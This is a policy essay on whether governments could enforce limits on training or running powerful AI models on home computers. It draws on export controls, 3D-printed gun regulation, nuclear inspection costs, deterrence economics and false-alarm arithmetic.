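Export controls can succeed even when some chips get through. A country needs thousands of chips to train leading models, so every shipment that customs officers stop slows it down. But at the crossing time, when one card is enough to train a capable model, stopping 96% of buyers would still leave thousands of people able to train one.

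The closest domestic equivalent would be a limit on the speed of new cards at the point of first sale. Regulators would deal with the same few manufacturers and could use the same measures, and Nvidia has shown that it can produce a compliant card quickly. But buyers could still combine several slower cards, and the limit would not affect cards already sold. It might also prompt a rush to buy before it took effect. BIS defended imposing its October 2022 rules quickly by saying that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile chipmaking equipment and supercomputer parts. A law that lowered the limit for home computers on a published schedule would give every customer the same kind of advance notice.

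## 3D-printed guns as a test of controls on home fabrication

Export controls work at the point of sale, where a government deals with a few large companies. A ban on home AI would also have to cover files that anyone can copy and machines that people already own. Governments have faced both problems together since 2013, when the first files for a 3D-printed gun appeared online. Having a printer and a gun file is much like having a gaming PC and a downloaded model. A 3D printer builds objects from a digital design, and the same printer can make a toy or part of a gun.

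### The order to remove the files

In May 2013 Cody Wilson, the founder of the American group Defense Distributed, published the files for a plastic pistol, the Liberator, along with a video of himself firing one. According to *Investigating the availability of 3D-printed firearm designs on the clear web*, police forces and researchers who tested the pistol found that it worked but could injure the shooter as well as the target.

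Within days the State Department ordered Wilson to take the files down, saying that posting them could amount to exporting weapons data without a licence. Wilson complied, but other websites kept copies. People had reportedly already downloaded the files about 100,000 times in two days, though nobody counted how many of them printed a gun.

Defense Distributed sued in 2015, arguing that the order violated its right to free speech. The courts refused to suspend the order while the case continued, but in 2018 the Trump administration settled and agreed to let the group publish. Several states then sued the government, and a federal judge in Seattle blocked the release the day before it was due. In 2021, after more litigation, the Commerce Department, which also controls exports of AI chips, took over responsibility for the files. Its rules require a licence to post ready-to-print gun files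 online. After eight years of legal dispute, the rules on who could publish the files had changed, but copies were still easy to find.

Meanwhile, designers improved on the Liberator. In 2020, a designer in Germany released a gun meant for people in countries with strict gun laws. *The emergence of 3D-printed firearms* (Schaufelbühl, Florquin and colleagues, 2024) describes printed guns as an increasingly cheap and reliable alternative to conventional ones.

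### The rule on gun kits

At first, most of the home-made guns that American police encountered came from kits of nearly finished parts. Sellers argued that a kit was not yet a gun, so they did not check buyers' backgrounds or add serial numbers. Police can't trace a gun to its buyer if it has no serial number, which is why people call these weapons "ghost guns".

In 2022 the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) extended gun law to kits that buyers can readily turn into a working weapon. Network for Public Health Law's *Bondi v. VanDerStok* explains that sellers of these kits now need a federal licence and must check buyers, record sales and add serial numbers. The Supreme Court upheld the rule 7–2 in March 2025. Justice Gorsuch wrote in his opinion that an "ordinary person, using ordinary tools, can finish the frame in minutes" (quoted in Roll Call's *Supreme Court upholds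 federal regulation of ‘ghost guns’*, 2025). Kits that take more skill or special tools may still fall outside the rule.

The rule depends on having a seller to regulate. Polymer80, once the largest maker of kits, closed in 2024 after lawsuits and new state and federal rules, according to The Smoking Gun's *Glock named top maker of crime guns recovered in US cities*. But no seller runs a background check on someone who prints a gun from a free file. Federal law also generally lets people make a gun for their own use, according to Consumer Rights Wiki's *New York 3D printer blocking technology mandate*, though New York and some other states do not.

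### What the police figures show

ATF's *Privately Made Firearms* counts the home-made guns that police recovered and submitted for tracing. The total includes conversion devices, small parts that turn a semi-automatic gun into a machine gun. The last column subtracts them.

| Year | All home-made guns and devices | Conversion devices | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 5,926 | 658 | 5,268 |
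| 2020 | 8,504 | 148 | 8,356 |
| 2021 | 19,273 | 1,542 | 17,731 |
| 2022 | 27,232 | 2,924 | 24,308 |
| 2023 | 27,490 | 5,816 | 21,674 |

ATF attributes the rise partly to better reporting, and believes police recovered many more home-made guns than they submitted. It doesn't say how many were printed. The remainder fell by 11% in 2023, the first full year of the kit rule, but a single year is weak evidence of the rule's effect.

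Massachusetts's *2025 Crime Gun Report* covers a longer period. Police there seized 316 home-made guns in 2022 and 196 in 2025, a fall of 38%, while handgun seizures fell by only 7%. These figures also count guns built from kits together with printed guns. But if everyone who lost access to kits had started printing, the total should have stayed about the same.

The best available count of printed guns comes from police records collected by the gun-control group Everytown. WYSU's *Thousands of guns are found at crime scenes* (2025) reports that 20 American cities recovered 32 printed guns in 2020 and 325 in 2024. Everytown's full data cover nearly 350,000 guns from more than 50 cities over five years, or about 70,000 a year. If the 20 cities accounted for two-fifths of those, printed guns made up roughly 1% of the guns they recovered in 2024. Recoveries of printed guns rose while total recoveries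 of crime guns fell, though some of the rise may have come from officers learning to recognise printed guns.

Conversion devices seem to have spread further than printed guns. In 2024, 28 cities reported more than 1,100 devices for Glock pistols alone. Only some of these were printed, and the counts of devices and printed guns come from different groups of cities. But adding one small part to a factory-made gun is easier than making a whole gun, much as fine-tuning an open-weight model is easier than training one.

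No public source gives a national total of prosecutions involving printed guns, which is the largest gap in the data. ATF opened 316 trafficking investigations involving home-made guns between 2017 and 2021, about 3% of its trafficking cases. That count includes cases involving guns made from kits and leaves out those that local police handled alone.

### Places with stricter gun laws

In December 2013 the British Home Office revised its guidance to make clear that the Firearms Act 1968 already banned 3D-printed guns, as Robertson (2013) reported in *UK Home Office adds formal ban on 3D-printed guns to firearms rules*. The Australian state of New South Wales went further in 2015 and made it a crime to possess files for printing guns, with a maximum sentence of 14 years.

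Printed guns have appeared despite strict laws. Schaufelbühl and colleagues found 186 cases involving them in media and police reports, mainly from North America, Europe and Oceania, with a marked rise since 2021. Their figures can't show whether people print guns more often in one country than another, because journalists and police don't report every case, and one case may involve many guns.

Differences within the United States are more informative. New York City, which has some of the country's strictest gun laws, recovered 33 printed guns in 2023 and 123 in 2024. David Pucino of the Giffords Law Center, which campaigns for gun control, told reporters that printed guns were spreading fastest where gun laws were strict and mattered less where ordinary guns were easy to get. Strict laws may still keep some people from getting guns, because although some New Yorkers print a gun they would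 have bought under looser laws, others may never print one.

No available evidence isolates the effect of banning the files themselves. Washington State will provide another test, since its governor signed a law on gun-making code and printers in March 2026. NRA-ILA (2026), the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, objects that the law bans private individuals from possessing the files. Such an offence lets prosecutors add a charge once police have searched someone's computer, but it doesn't help police work out whose computer to search.

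### Why so few people print guns

Skill and quality seem to have been the main barriers in the early years. Seven years after the Liberator's release, 20 cities together recovered only 32 printed guns, even though the files were free. Since then, the designs have improved, and printers have become cheap and common. ABC News' *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (2026) cites an industry association's estimate that the number of printers worldwide grew from 30,000 in 2012 to over 3 million. Better designs also made printers that people already owned more useful for making guns, just as better algorithms make old gaming cards more useful for AI. The tenfold rise in recoveries since 2020 suggests that skill is now a much weaker barrier.

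Ammunition is a separate obstacle because people who print guns still have to get it from someone else. *Printing Insecurity* noted in 2014 that nobody could print bullets out of plastic. This hardly matters in much of the United States, where shops sell ammunition to most adults. New York began background checks on ammunition buyers in September 2023, yet recoveries of printed guns in New York City almost quadrupled the following year. Ammunition probably limits use more in Britain, where buyers generally need a certificate, but no study here separates its effect from that of the ban on guns.

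American federal law treats one main component as the gun and leaves most of the others largely unregulated, while European countries control more of them. Printing the main component is therefore more useful in the United States, where a conventional gun is also easier to buy.

The risk of arrest depends largely on what people do after printing. In two cases that ATF describes, selling guns or posting online drew attention to the suspects. Investigators in Wisconsin found a convicted felon who was making guns in a basement and trading some of them for methamphetamine. One was a plastic pistol that an airport metal detector failed to register. The felon received 46 months in prison. In Ohio, police investigating extremism among current and former members of the National Guard found two suspects through social media, one of whom received 71 months. Someone who printed a single gun and told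 nobody would have been much harder to find. Nobody knows how many people the risk of arrest deters, because those who decide against printing a gun don't appear in any statistics.

The simplest explanation for the low American numbers may be that criminals can usually get a better gun another way, and Pucino's observation about New York supports this. A ban on AI could not rely on people having such alternatives, because if a government banned a capability everywhere, people who wanted it would have no easy substitute. New York is therefore a closer parallel than states where guns are easy to buy.

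### Printers that refuse to make gun parts

Two states have now moved to regulate the printers themselves. New York's law, which the governor signed in May 2026, will ban the sale of any printer that can print a file without first checking it for gun parts. The state may build a library of gun files, including scans of seized weapons, and share it with printer makers and software companies. Sellers in the gun industry who break the rule face a penalty of $5,000 per printer. The requirement can't take effect before 2029, and a group of experts can postpone it if they find the technology isn't feasible. New York also made it a felony to manufacture major gun components without a licence, as City & State New York (2026) reported.

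California's version became much weaker in the legislature. The June bill would have banned sales of any printer that lacked blocking technology or was missing from a state list, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026). Earlier drafts also made it a crime to disable the block to make guns. Opponents included hobbyists' workshops and aerospace companies. The final law, described in CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026), bans sales of printers without the technology only after ASTM International, a private standards body, has published a standard for it and the state has written its own requirements. If ASTM has published nothing by July 2029, the state no longer has to check for one. Udinmwen's *California’s new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology* (2026) adds that existing printers are exempt.

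Supporters and critics disagree about whether a printer can recognise a gun part. Physna, which sells software for comparing shapes, told reporters the technology was ready. But Fabbaloo's *California’s AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Is Weakened* (2026) argues that software can analyse only a part's shape and can't tell a gun barrel from an ordinary tube. The head of the Association of 3D Printing, which supports both states' efforts, predicted the block would not work because criminals would alter the designs or print elsewhere. A stricter filter would catch more altered designs but also reject more harmless parts.

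The block also has to work when the printer's owner tries to bypass it. Washington State's *HB 2321* would have required it to withstand "a user with significant technical skill", but the bill stalled. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argues in *The Dangers of California’s Legislation to Censor 3D Printing* (2026) that compulsory blocks would criminalise open-source alternatives and expose users to surveillance.

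Limits built into computers would face the same objections and a harder technical problem. Software can compare the shape of a gun part with a library, but training a dangerous model involves much the same arithmetic as training a harmless one. There are also only about 3 million printers, fewer than half the number of gaming PCs with a tenth of an H100's speed, and most households can manage without one. If regulators can't make blocking work on printers, they are unlikely to succeed on general-purpose computers.

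### Where the comparison with AI fails

Each printed gun takes time and material to make, and it can hurt only people within range. A trained model costs almost nothing to copy, so one person who broke a ban could supply thousands of others, and a user could attack computers in another country. A city may be able to tolerate a hundred printed guns a year. The number of illegal models a government could tolerate would depend on what they could do, and even one might be too many if it posed the dangers that MIRI's treaty is meant to prevent.

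A printed gun is also physical evidence that officers can seize, and every count of printed guns depends on such seizures. An illegal model might exist only as an encrypted file on its owner's disk. A hacked company might find traces of the attack in its records but be unable to tell whether an AI model was involved, let alone where it ran. A government enforcing a ban on home AI would therefore have much poorer data than the incomplete figures on printed guns.

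Once a model runs at home, it needs no further supplies comparable to a gun's ammunition, except electricity. The nearest counterpart to ammunition is whatever a user needs to do harm with the model's answers, such as the DNA and laboratory equipment for making a pathogen, but a hacker needs nothing comparable.

Training AI at home is currently easier to control than making guns at home, because a hobbyist can print a gun's parts in days, while a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP on one gaming card would take centuries. But running a downloaded model is easier than making a gun, since the user doesn't have to find other parts or assemble anything.

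## What monitoring and deterrence would cost at each scale

A government that banned certain AI models on home computers would have to pay for inspectors, registers and investigations, and the cost would depend mainly on how many places it had to watch. Keeping inspectors around the clock at the world's 700 largest data centres would cost roughly $4 billion a year. Inspecting each of the 7 million fastest gaming PCs for one day a year would cost about $19 billion annually, and the inspectors would be working in people's homes.

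Nobody has run such a system, so these estimates are based on unit costs from nuclear inspections and gun licensing. Euros are converted at $1.15 and pounds at $1.30.

### Large data centres

MIRI's draft treaty calls for continuous checks at every declared site. Scher and colleagues suggest using resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and rerunning some of the owner's declared jobs to see whether the results match. If inspectors still can't tell what the chips are doing, the chips must stay off.

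The closest precedent is nuclear power, where the US government keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial plant. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) sets an hourly rate of $337 for professional work, including support staff and overheads, and assumes that each employee does 1,481 hours of such work a year. At that rate, one inspector costs about $499,000 a year, and two at each of 700 data centres would cost about $700 million a year.

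Two people can't cover every hour of the week, though. Filling one post day and night takes nearly six inspectors and costs about $3 million a year. Keeping both an American and a Chinese inspector on site at all times would cost $5.9 million a year per site, or $4.1 billion for all 700. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's budget for operating reactors, which also covers licensing and research, is a similar $7.2 million per reactor. At that rate, 700 sites would cost $5 billion.

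The industry could afford inspection. At the 2025 price of an H100, the chips in an average site of this size would cost about $1.5 billion, so inspection would add 0.4% of that each year. American law requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to recover most of its budget from the companies it regulates, and AI companies could pay for inspection in the same way.

### Smaller clusters

About 27,000 clusters probably have between 16 and 10,000 H100-equivalents. Inspectors would visit most of these sites rather than live beside them, as International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors do when they check that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) allots €171.4 million to nuclear verification in 2026. In 2024 the agency carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 sites, according to Nuclear Engineering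 International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. Dividing the 2026 budget by the number of sites checked in 2024 gives about €130,000, or $150,000, per site. Nuclear Engineering International also reported that inspectors spent over 14,000 days in the field in 2023, or about 11 days per site.

Monitoring 27,000 clusters at the same intensity would cost about $4.1 billion a year, more than 20 times what the IAEA spends on verification. But a room with 20 chips needs less attention than a uranium enrichment plant. If each cluster took only 24 hours of staff time a year, including travel and paperwork, the annual total would be about $220 million.

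The treaty would cut the number of sites by moving the smaller clusters into monitored data centres. If all the clusters in this tier moved, their chips would fill about 56 sites of average size, and guarding those day and night would cost about $330 million a year. Governments could also offer to buy the chips. Those in clusters of 16 to 100 H100-equivalents would cost roughly $25 billion at 2025 prices, although governments could then rent them out for permitted work.

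Records would replace some of the inspectors' work. Under the draft treaty, each country would update its register of clusters every 90 days, with the location and serial number of each chip where available, and give two weeks' notice before moving any. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes a system modelled on chemical-weapons inspections. Chips and cloud companies would supply usage records linked to customers' verified identities, and inspectors would audit major data centres and make surprise visits to suspicious ones.

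All these costs apply only if inspectors know where the clusters are. Scher and colleagues rate how useful various methods would be to a government looking for clusters in its own country. The table shows some of their ratings by cluster size, in H100-equivalents.

| Method | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 16 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial images | Very useful | Somewhat | | | |
| Monitoring of electricity use | Somewhat | | | | |
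| Sales and supply records | Very useful | Very useful | Somewhat | Somewhat | |
| Inspections | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Somewhat | |
| Compulsory reporting by owners | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | |
| Sting operations | | | Very useful | Very useful | |

As clusters shrink, the methods that work change from watching buildings to questioning and deceiving people. The last column is blank for every method listed. A single H100 draws about 700 watts, roughly as much as an average American home, so an electricity company would have trouble distinguishing its power use from a heater's.

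Barnett also suggests that internet providers could look for the unusual data traffic produced when people link many small clusters over the internet to train one model. A skilled operator might disguise this traffic, and someone training on a single machine wouldn't produce it.

### Homes

For home computers, the nearest comparison is a gun licence. British police check applicants' backgrounds and visit their homes to make sure the guns will be secure, according to the Home Office's *Firearms licensing fees* (2025). The government sets the fees to recover the full cost. Since June 2026 a new firearm certificate has cost £204 and a renewal £135, according to Shooting UK's *Firearms licensing fees rise June 2026* (2026), and a certificate lasts five years. At the price of a new certificate, licensing home computers would cost about $53 per owner a year.

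That is cheap, but British police granted or renewed only about 99,000 certificates in the year to March 2024. At that rate, licensing 7 million gaming PCs would take 71 years. Licensing would also reveal very little, because a visit every five years would show that a computer exists and who owns it, but not what it has been used for.

Finding that out would mean examining the machine. If that takes one eight-hour day, it would cost about $2,700 at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rate. It would be cheaper to put monitoring software on every device and examine a machine only when the software raises an alarm. The next table compares the three methods. The software column includes only the cost of following up false alarms, assuming the software wrongly flags 1% of owners each year. Writing the software and protecting it from tampering would cost extra.

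| Tier | Number | Licence | Software and follow-up | Examination of every machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sites with 1 to 16 H100-equivalents | 400,000 | $21 million | $11 million | $1.1 billion |
| Gaming PCs with a tenth of an H100's speed | 7 million | $370 million | $190 million | $19 billion |
| PCs with a hundredth of an H100's speed | 150 million | $8 billion | $4 billion | $400 billion |
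| Phones and ordinary PCs | 1.5 billion | $80 billion | $40 billion | $4 trillion |

Examining every gaming PC in the second row once a year would take about 38,000 full-time inspectors, and each examination would cost more than the $2,500 Epoch AI assumed for a top gaming card. That works out to about $16,000 a year for each H100-equivalent of computing power, compared with about $115 for guarding the largest data centres.

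The bottom row would matter only for a ban on running models, since no phone could train a large one within a human lifetime. Examining every phone and PC would cost more than 3% of the world's annual output. Bostrom's estimate for continuous surveillance of everyone is much lower, at $140 per person, because software would do most of the monitoring.

As enforcement extends from data centres to homes, it becomes much more intrusive before it becomes much more expensive. A data-centre company can accept inspectors as a condition of doing business, and American law lets officials enter some closely regulated businesses without a warrant, but officials normally need a warrant or the owner's consent to search a home. If judges issued warrants only where there was specific evidence, yearly checks of every gaming PC would be impossible, whatever the budget.

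These totals could be far too low, because large registers have gone badly over budget. Canada's Auditor General reported in 2002 that the country's gun registration programme, first expected to cost taxpayers a net C$2 million, would cost more than C$1 billion by 2005.

### Becker's model of deterrence

An authority doesn't have to examine every machine if the fear of punishment keeps most owners from breaking the law. The standard account of how this works comes from the economist Gary Becker's 1968 paper *Crime and Punishment*. Becker treated offenders as people who weigh costs and benefits. In the simplest version, a person offends if

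G > p × F

where *G* is the gain from the offence, *p* is the probability of detection and punishment, and *F* is the penalty, measured in the same units as the gain. Someone who stands to gain $20,000 would be deterred by a 10% chance of losing more than $200,000.

Under the formula, halving the chance of being caught (*p*) and doubling the fine (*F*) leaves the expected penalty unchanged. Detection requires paying inspectors, while a larger fine costs almost nothing to impose, so it seems a government could save money by catching few people and fining them very heavily.

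This stops working when *p* is very small. People can't lose more money than they have or serve more years than they have left to live. If an owner has $200,000 and *p* is one in a thousand, no fine can outweigh a gain of more than $200. Prison raises the limit, but most people care less about a punishment that is years away, and many ignore very small risks. Becker accepted that offenders seem to respond more to the probability of punishment than to its size, and interpreted this as a taste for risk.

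Very heavy penalties also have side effects. The economist George Stigler pointed out in 1970 that if minor and serious crimes carry the same punishment, someone who has committed the minor one has no reason to stop there. A student who faced life in prison for training a slightly oversized model would have nothing more to lose by making it dangerous. Juries may also refuse to convict when the penalty seems too harsh for the crime, which lowers *p* again.

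The model also leaves out the people in Bostrom's argument, who would cause mass destruction whatever the penalty.

### A fixed budget and more owners

If an authority checks *B* of *N* owners at random each year, each owner's chance of being checked that year is *B*/*N*. The next table is based on 10,000 day-long checks, which would cost about $27 million, and on the optimistic assumption that each check uncovers any violation. The last column gives the penalty needed to outweigh a gain of $20,000.

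| Owners or sites to watch | Chance of a check in a year | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|
| 28,000 | 36% | $56,000 |
| 435,000 | 2.3% | $870,000 |
| 7 million | 0.14% | $14 million |
| 150 million | 0.007% | $300 million |
| 1.5 billion | 0.0007% | $3 billion |

A company with a server room can pay $56,000, but hardly any owner of a gaming PC could pay $14 million. To keep the chance at 36% for gaming PCs, the authority would need 2.5 million checks a year, costing almost $7 billion.

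Real investigators follow leads rather than choosing people at random. Suppose that tips and purchase records let them pick out 1% of gaming-PC owners, and that this group includes half of all offenders. If they made 10,000 checks among those 70,000 people, an offender's average chance of detection would rise from 0.14% to about 7%. But someone who used a PC bought years ago and told nobody would probably be in the other 99% and face no checks.

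The kind of offence also affects how easy it is to detect. Investigators have a year to find a training run that takes a year, but someone could use a forbidden model for an hour and then delete it.

When more people break a limit, each offender's chance of being caught can fall. Suppose 1,000 people are tempted to train a forbidden model, each will do so if the chance of punishment is below 20%, and the authority can fully investigate 100 cases a year. If only 50 people offend, the authority can investigate them all, and everyone else sees that offenders get caught. If all 1,000 offend, it can investigate only 10% of them, which is too few to deter anyone. The same budget can therefore sustain either wide compliance or wide violation, depending on whether the number of offenders starts below or above 500.

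In the 2009 book *When Brute Force Fails*, the criminologist Mark Kleiman argued that police should concentrate on a small group or area until people there obey the law, then move on, rather than spread their efforts evenly. This approach suits offenders whom the police can identify, such as people on probation. It would help against companies selling banned models or well-known online groups that train them, but much less against scattered individuals.

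A falling threshold makes the bad outcome more likely because it brings more owners under the limit every year. Lowering the threshold from one H100-equivalent to a tenth of one would divide each owner's chance of a random check by about 16, unless the budget grew by the same factor.

### Evidence that certainty matters more than severity

Daniel Nagin's 2013 review *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* concluded that the evidence for a deterrent effect is much stronger for the certainty of arrest than for longer sentences.

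One of the clearest studies of certainty comes from Buenos Aires. After terrorists bombed a Jewish community centre in 1994, the government posted police outside the city's Jewish and Muslim institutions. The guards' locations did not depend on local crime rates, which made the guards' effect easier to isolate. Rafael Di Tella and Ernesto Schargrodsky found that car thefts fell by about 75% on the guarded blocks but hardly changed one or two blocks away.

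Longer prison sentences seem to deter crime much less. David Lee and Justin McCrary studied young offenders in Florida, who face much harsher punishment once they turn 18. If severity deterred them strongly, arrests for serious crimes should have dropped sharply at that age, but they fell by only about 2%.

Neither study involved people like those who would train an illegal model. Someone training an illegal model would plan for months and might care more about the result than a car thief does, so they may pay more attention to the length of the sentence. But the Buenos Aires result suggests that people respond to enforcement they can see nearby, and few owners of home computers would ever see an inspector.

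### Alcohol, file sharing and gun registration

The United States banned the manufacture and sale of alcohol from 1920 to 1933. Because nobody kept sales records for the illegal trade, the economists Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel estimated consumption from deaths caused by drinking and arrests for drunkenness. They found that consumption first fell to about 30% of its earlier level, then recovered to 60% or 70% within several years. The ban's effect weakened as illegal suppliers became established. A market in forbidden models could recover faster, because a supplier can copy a model without the equipment needed to make alcohol.

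Sweden's law against illegal file sharing is a closer parallel to a ban on downloaded models. The law, which took effect in April 2009, made it easier for copyright holders to identify people who shared music and films illegally. Adrian Adermon and Che-Yuan Liang found that internet traffic fell by roughly a sixth over the next six months, and that music sales rose. The effect then faded, possibly because the courts handled few cases and were slow. Users seem to have been deterred until they learned that they were unlikely to be caught.

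New Zealand has had more success with a register. Its police license gun owners, but until June 2023 they had no full record of which guns each person had. Owners have five years to register their guns. After three years, 138,115 of 219,955 licence holders (63%) had done so, according to New Zealand Police's *NZ gaining a complete picture of all lawfully-held firearms* (2026), up from 36% in May 2025 (Scoop's *Firearms Registry Cracks 400,000th Firearm*). At the pace of the past year, all licence holders would have registered by early 2028, a few months before the deadline, though the last owners may be slower.

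New Zealand's Firearms Safety Authority (2025) reports that an early review found the firearms register cost-effective and judged that it helped keep guns off the black market. But the police began with a list of every licence holder and can contact anyone who fails to register. No government has a similar list of people who own gaming cards. A register also records only what people declare. The figures don't cover guns owned by people without a licence, who correspond to the people that enforcers of an AI ban would most need to find.

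### False alarms

Software could watch every machine much more cheaply than inspectors could, but it would make mistakes. Suppose that 5 million people own a powerful gaming PC and 50 of them are training a forbidden model. A test catches 99% of offenders and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else:

Offenders flagged: 50 × 0.99 ≈ 50

Innocent owners flagged: 4,999,950 × 0.01 ≈ 50,000

Even with a test that is right 99% of the time, investigators would have to rule out about a thousand innocent people for each offender, because almost everyone tested would be innocent.

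Examining all 50,000 machines for a day each would cost $135 million. If the software ran the test every month and its errors fell on different people each time, about 11% of owners, or 570,000 people, would face at least one false accusation in a year.

A second, equally accurate test could help. If its mistakes were unrelated to the first test's, only about 500 innocent people would fail both, along with 49 offenders. But the mistakes probably would be related. A student training a permitted model all night or someone rendering a long animation would trigger both tests for the same reason. To produce no more than one false alarm for each real offender, the combined tests would have to wrongly flag at most one owner in 100,000.

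The authority could also set a higher threshold for an alarm, but it would then miss more offenders. Whether that is acceptable depends on the harm a missed offender could do. A tax office can let some cheats go, but an agency trying to prevent an engineered pandemic would want to follow up even weak alarms, and would search many more innocent people as a result.

### When one success is enough

Suppose deterrence works on almost everyone, but 20 people a year still try to build a forbidden model. Each has a 95% chance of being stopped. The chance that all 20 fail is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 64%.

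If the 20 people were fraudsters, stopping 95% of attempts would prevent about 95% of the losses. But if one success could cause a catastrophe, stopping the other 19 people wouldn't reduce the damage from it. The table shows the chance of at least one success in a year for other numbers of offenders and chances of stopping each one.

| People who try each year | 95% stopped | 99% stopped | 99.9% stopped |
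|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 64% | 18% | 2% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% | 10% |

Bostrom's guess that more than one person in a million would cause mass destruction implies at least seven such people among 7 million owners of fast gaming PCs. Nobody knows the real number, or how many of them would have the skill to succeed.

The calculation assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails independently. If all 20 people used the same method, and the authority had a 95% chance of detecting it, the chance of any success would be only 5%. But if detection failed, all 20 would succeed. People who share advice online may end up using the same method, since others soon copy a trick that works.

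Partial enforcement can still delay the first successful attempt. If 20 people try every year and nobody stops them, a success in the first year is close to certain. If enforcement stops 95% of attempts, the first success comes on average in the second year. If it stops 99%, the first success takes about five and a half years on average, or about 20 years if deterrence also cuts the number of attempts from 20 to 5 a year. Deterrence and detection multiply each other's effect, so a modest improvement in both may add more delay than a large improvement in one.

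The delay is valuable if people use it to build other protections, such as screening DNA orders, but less so if falling computing requirements let more people try. The 20 attempts might become 40 or 100 within a few years, and the authority would have to stop a larger share of them to keep the yearly risk the same.

The same arithmetic is a reason to act at the larger tiers first. Stopping 95% of attempts is more plausible when there are 28,000 sites to watch. Most of those sites belong to companies whose staff might report a crime, whereas a person working alone at home has no colleagues who could report one.

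### Trials that would narrow the estimates

Cost estimates vary most for clusters of 16 to 10,000 H100-equivalents, from $220 million to $4.1 billion in total, depending on how long inspectors spend at each site. Scher and Thiergart note that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, without waiting for better hardware. A government could therefore send teams to a few dozen clusters of different sizes and record how many hours they need. The Home Office did something similar for gun licences in 2023, when it collected data from 31 police forces on how long each step took.

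Some of the chosen sites should hide a forbidden training run, with the owner's cooperation, so that the trial measures detection as well as cost. If inspectors found all 60 hidden runs, the government could be reasonably confident that they would find at least 95% of similar ones. If they found 30 out of 30, that figure would be only about 90%.

For home computers, the false-alarm rate is the most useful number to measure. Volunteers could run monitoring software on their own PCs for several months, with the results going only to researchers. The group should include many students, animators and hobby programmers, whose computers run the heaviest workloads. To show that the software wrongly flags fewer than one owner in 100,000, the trial would need about 300,000 innocent participants and no false alarms. A trial with 1,000 participants could be enough to rule the software out, since it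 would reveal an error rate of 1%.

A registration trial would cost less. One country could ask buyers of one new model of gaming card to register it, then compare the register with the maker's sales figures after a year. A second comparison a few years later would show how many entries had gone out of date.

No experiment would show how many people would not be deterred by any penalty. Police records of people who tried to obtain biological or chemical weapons might give a rough minimum, since they would show how many made a serious attempt when the equipment was harder to get.
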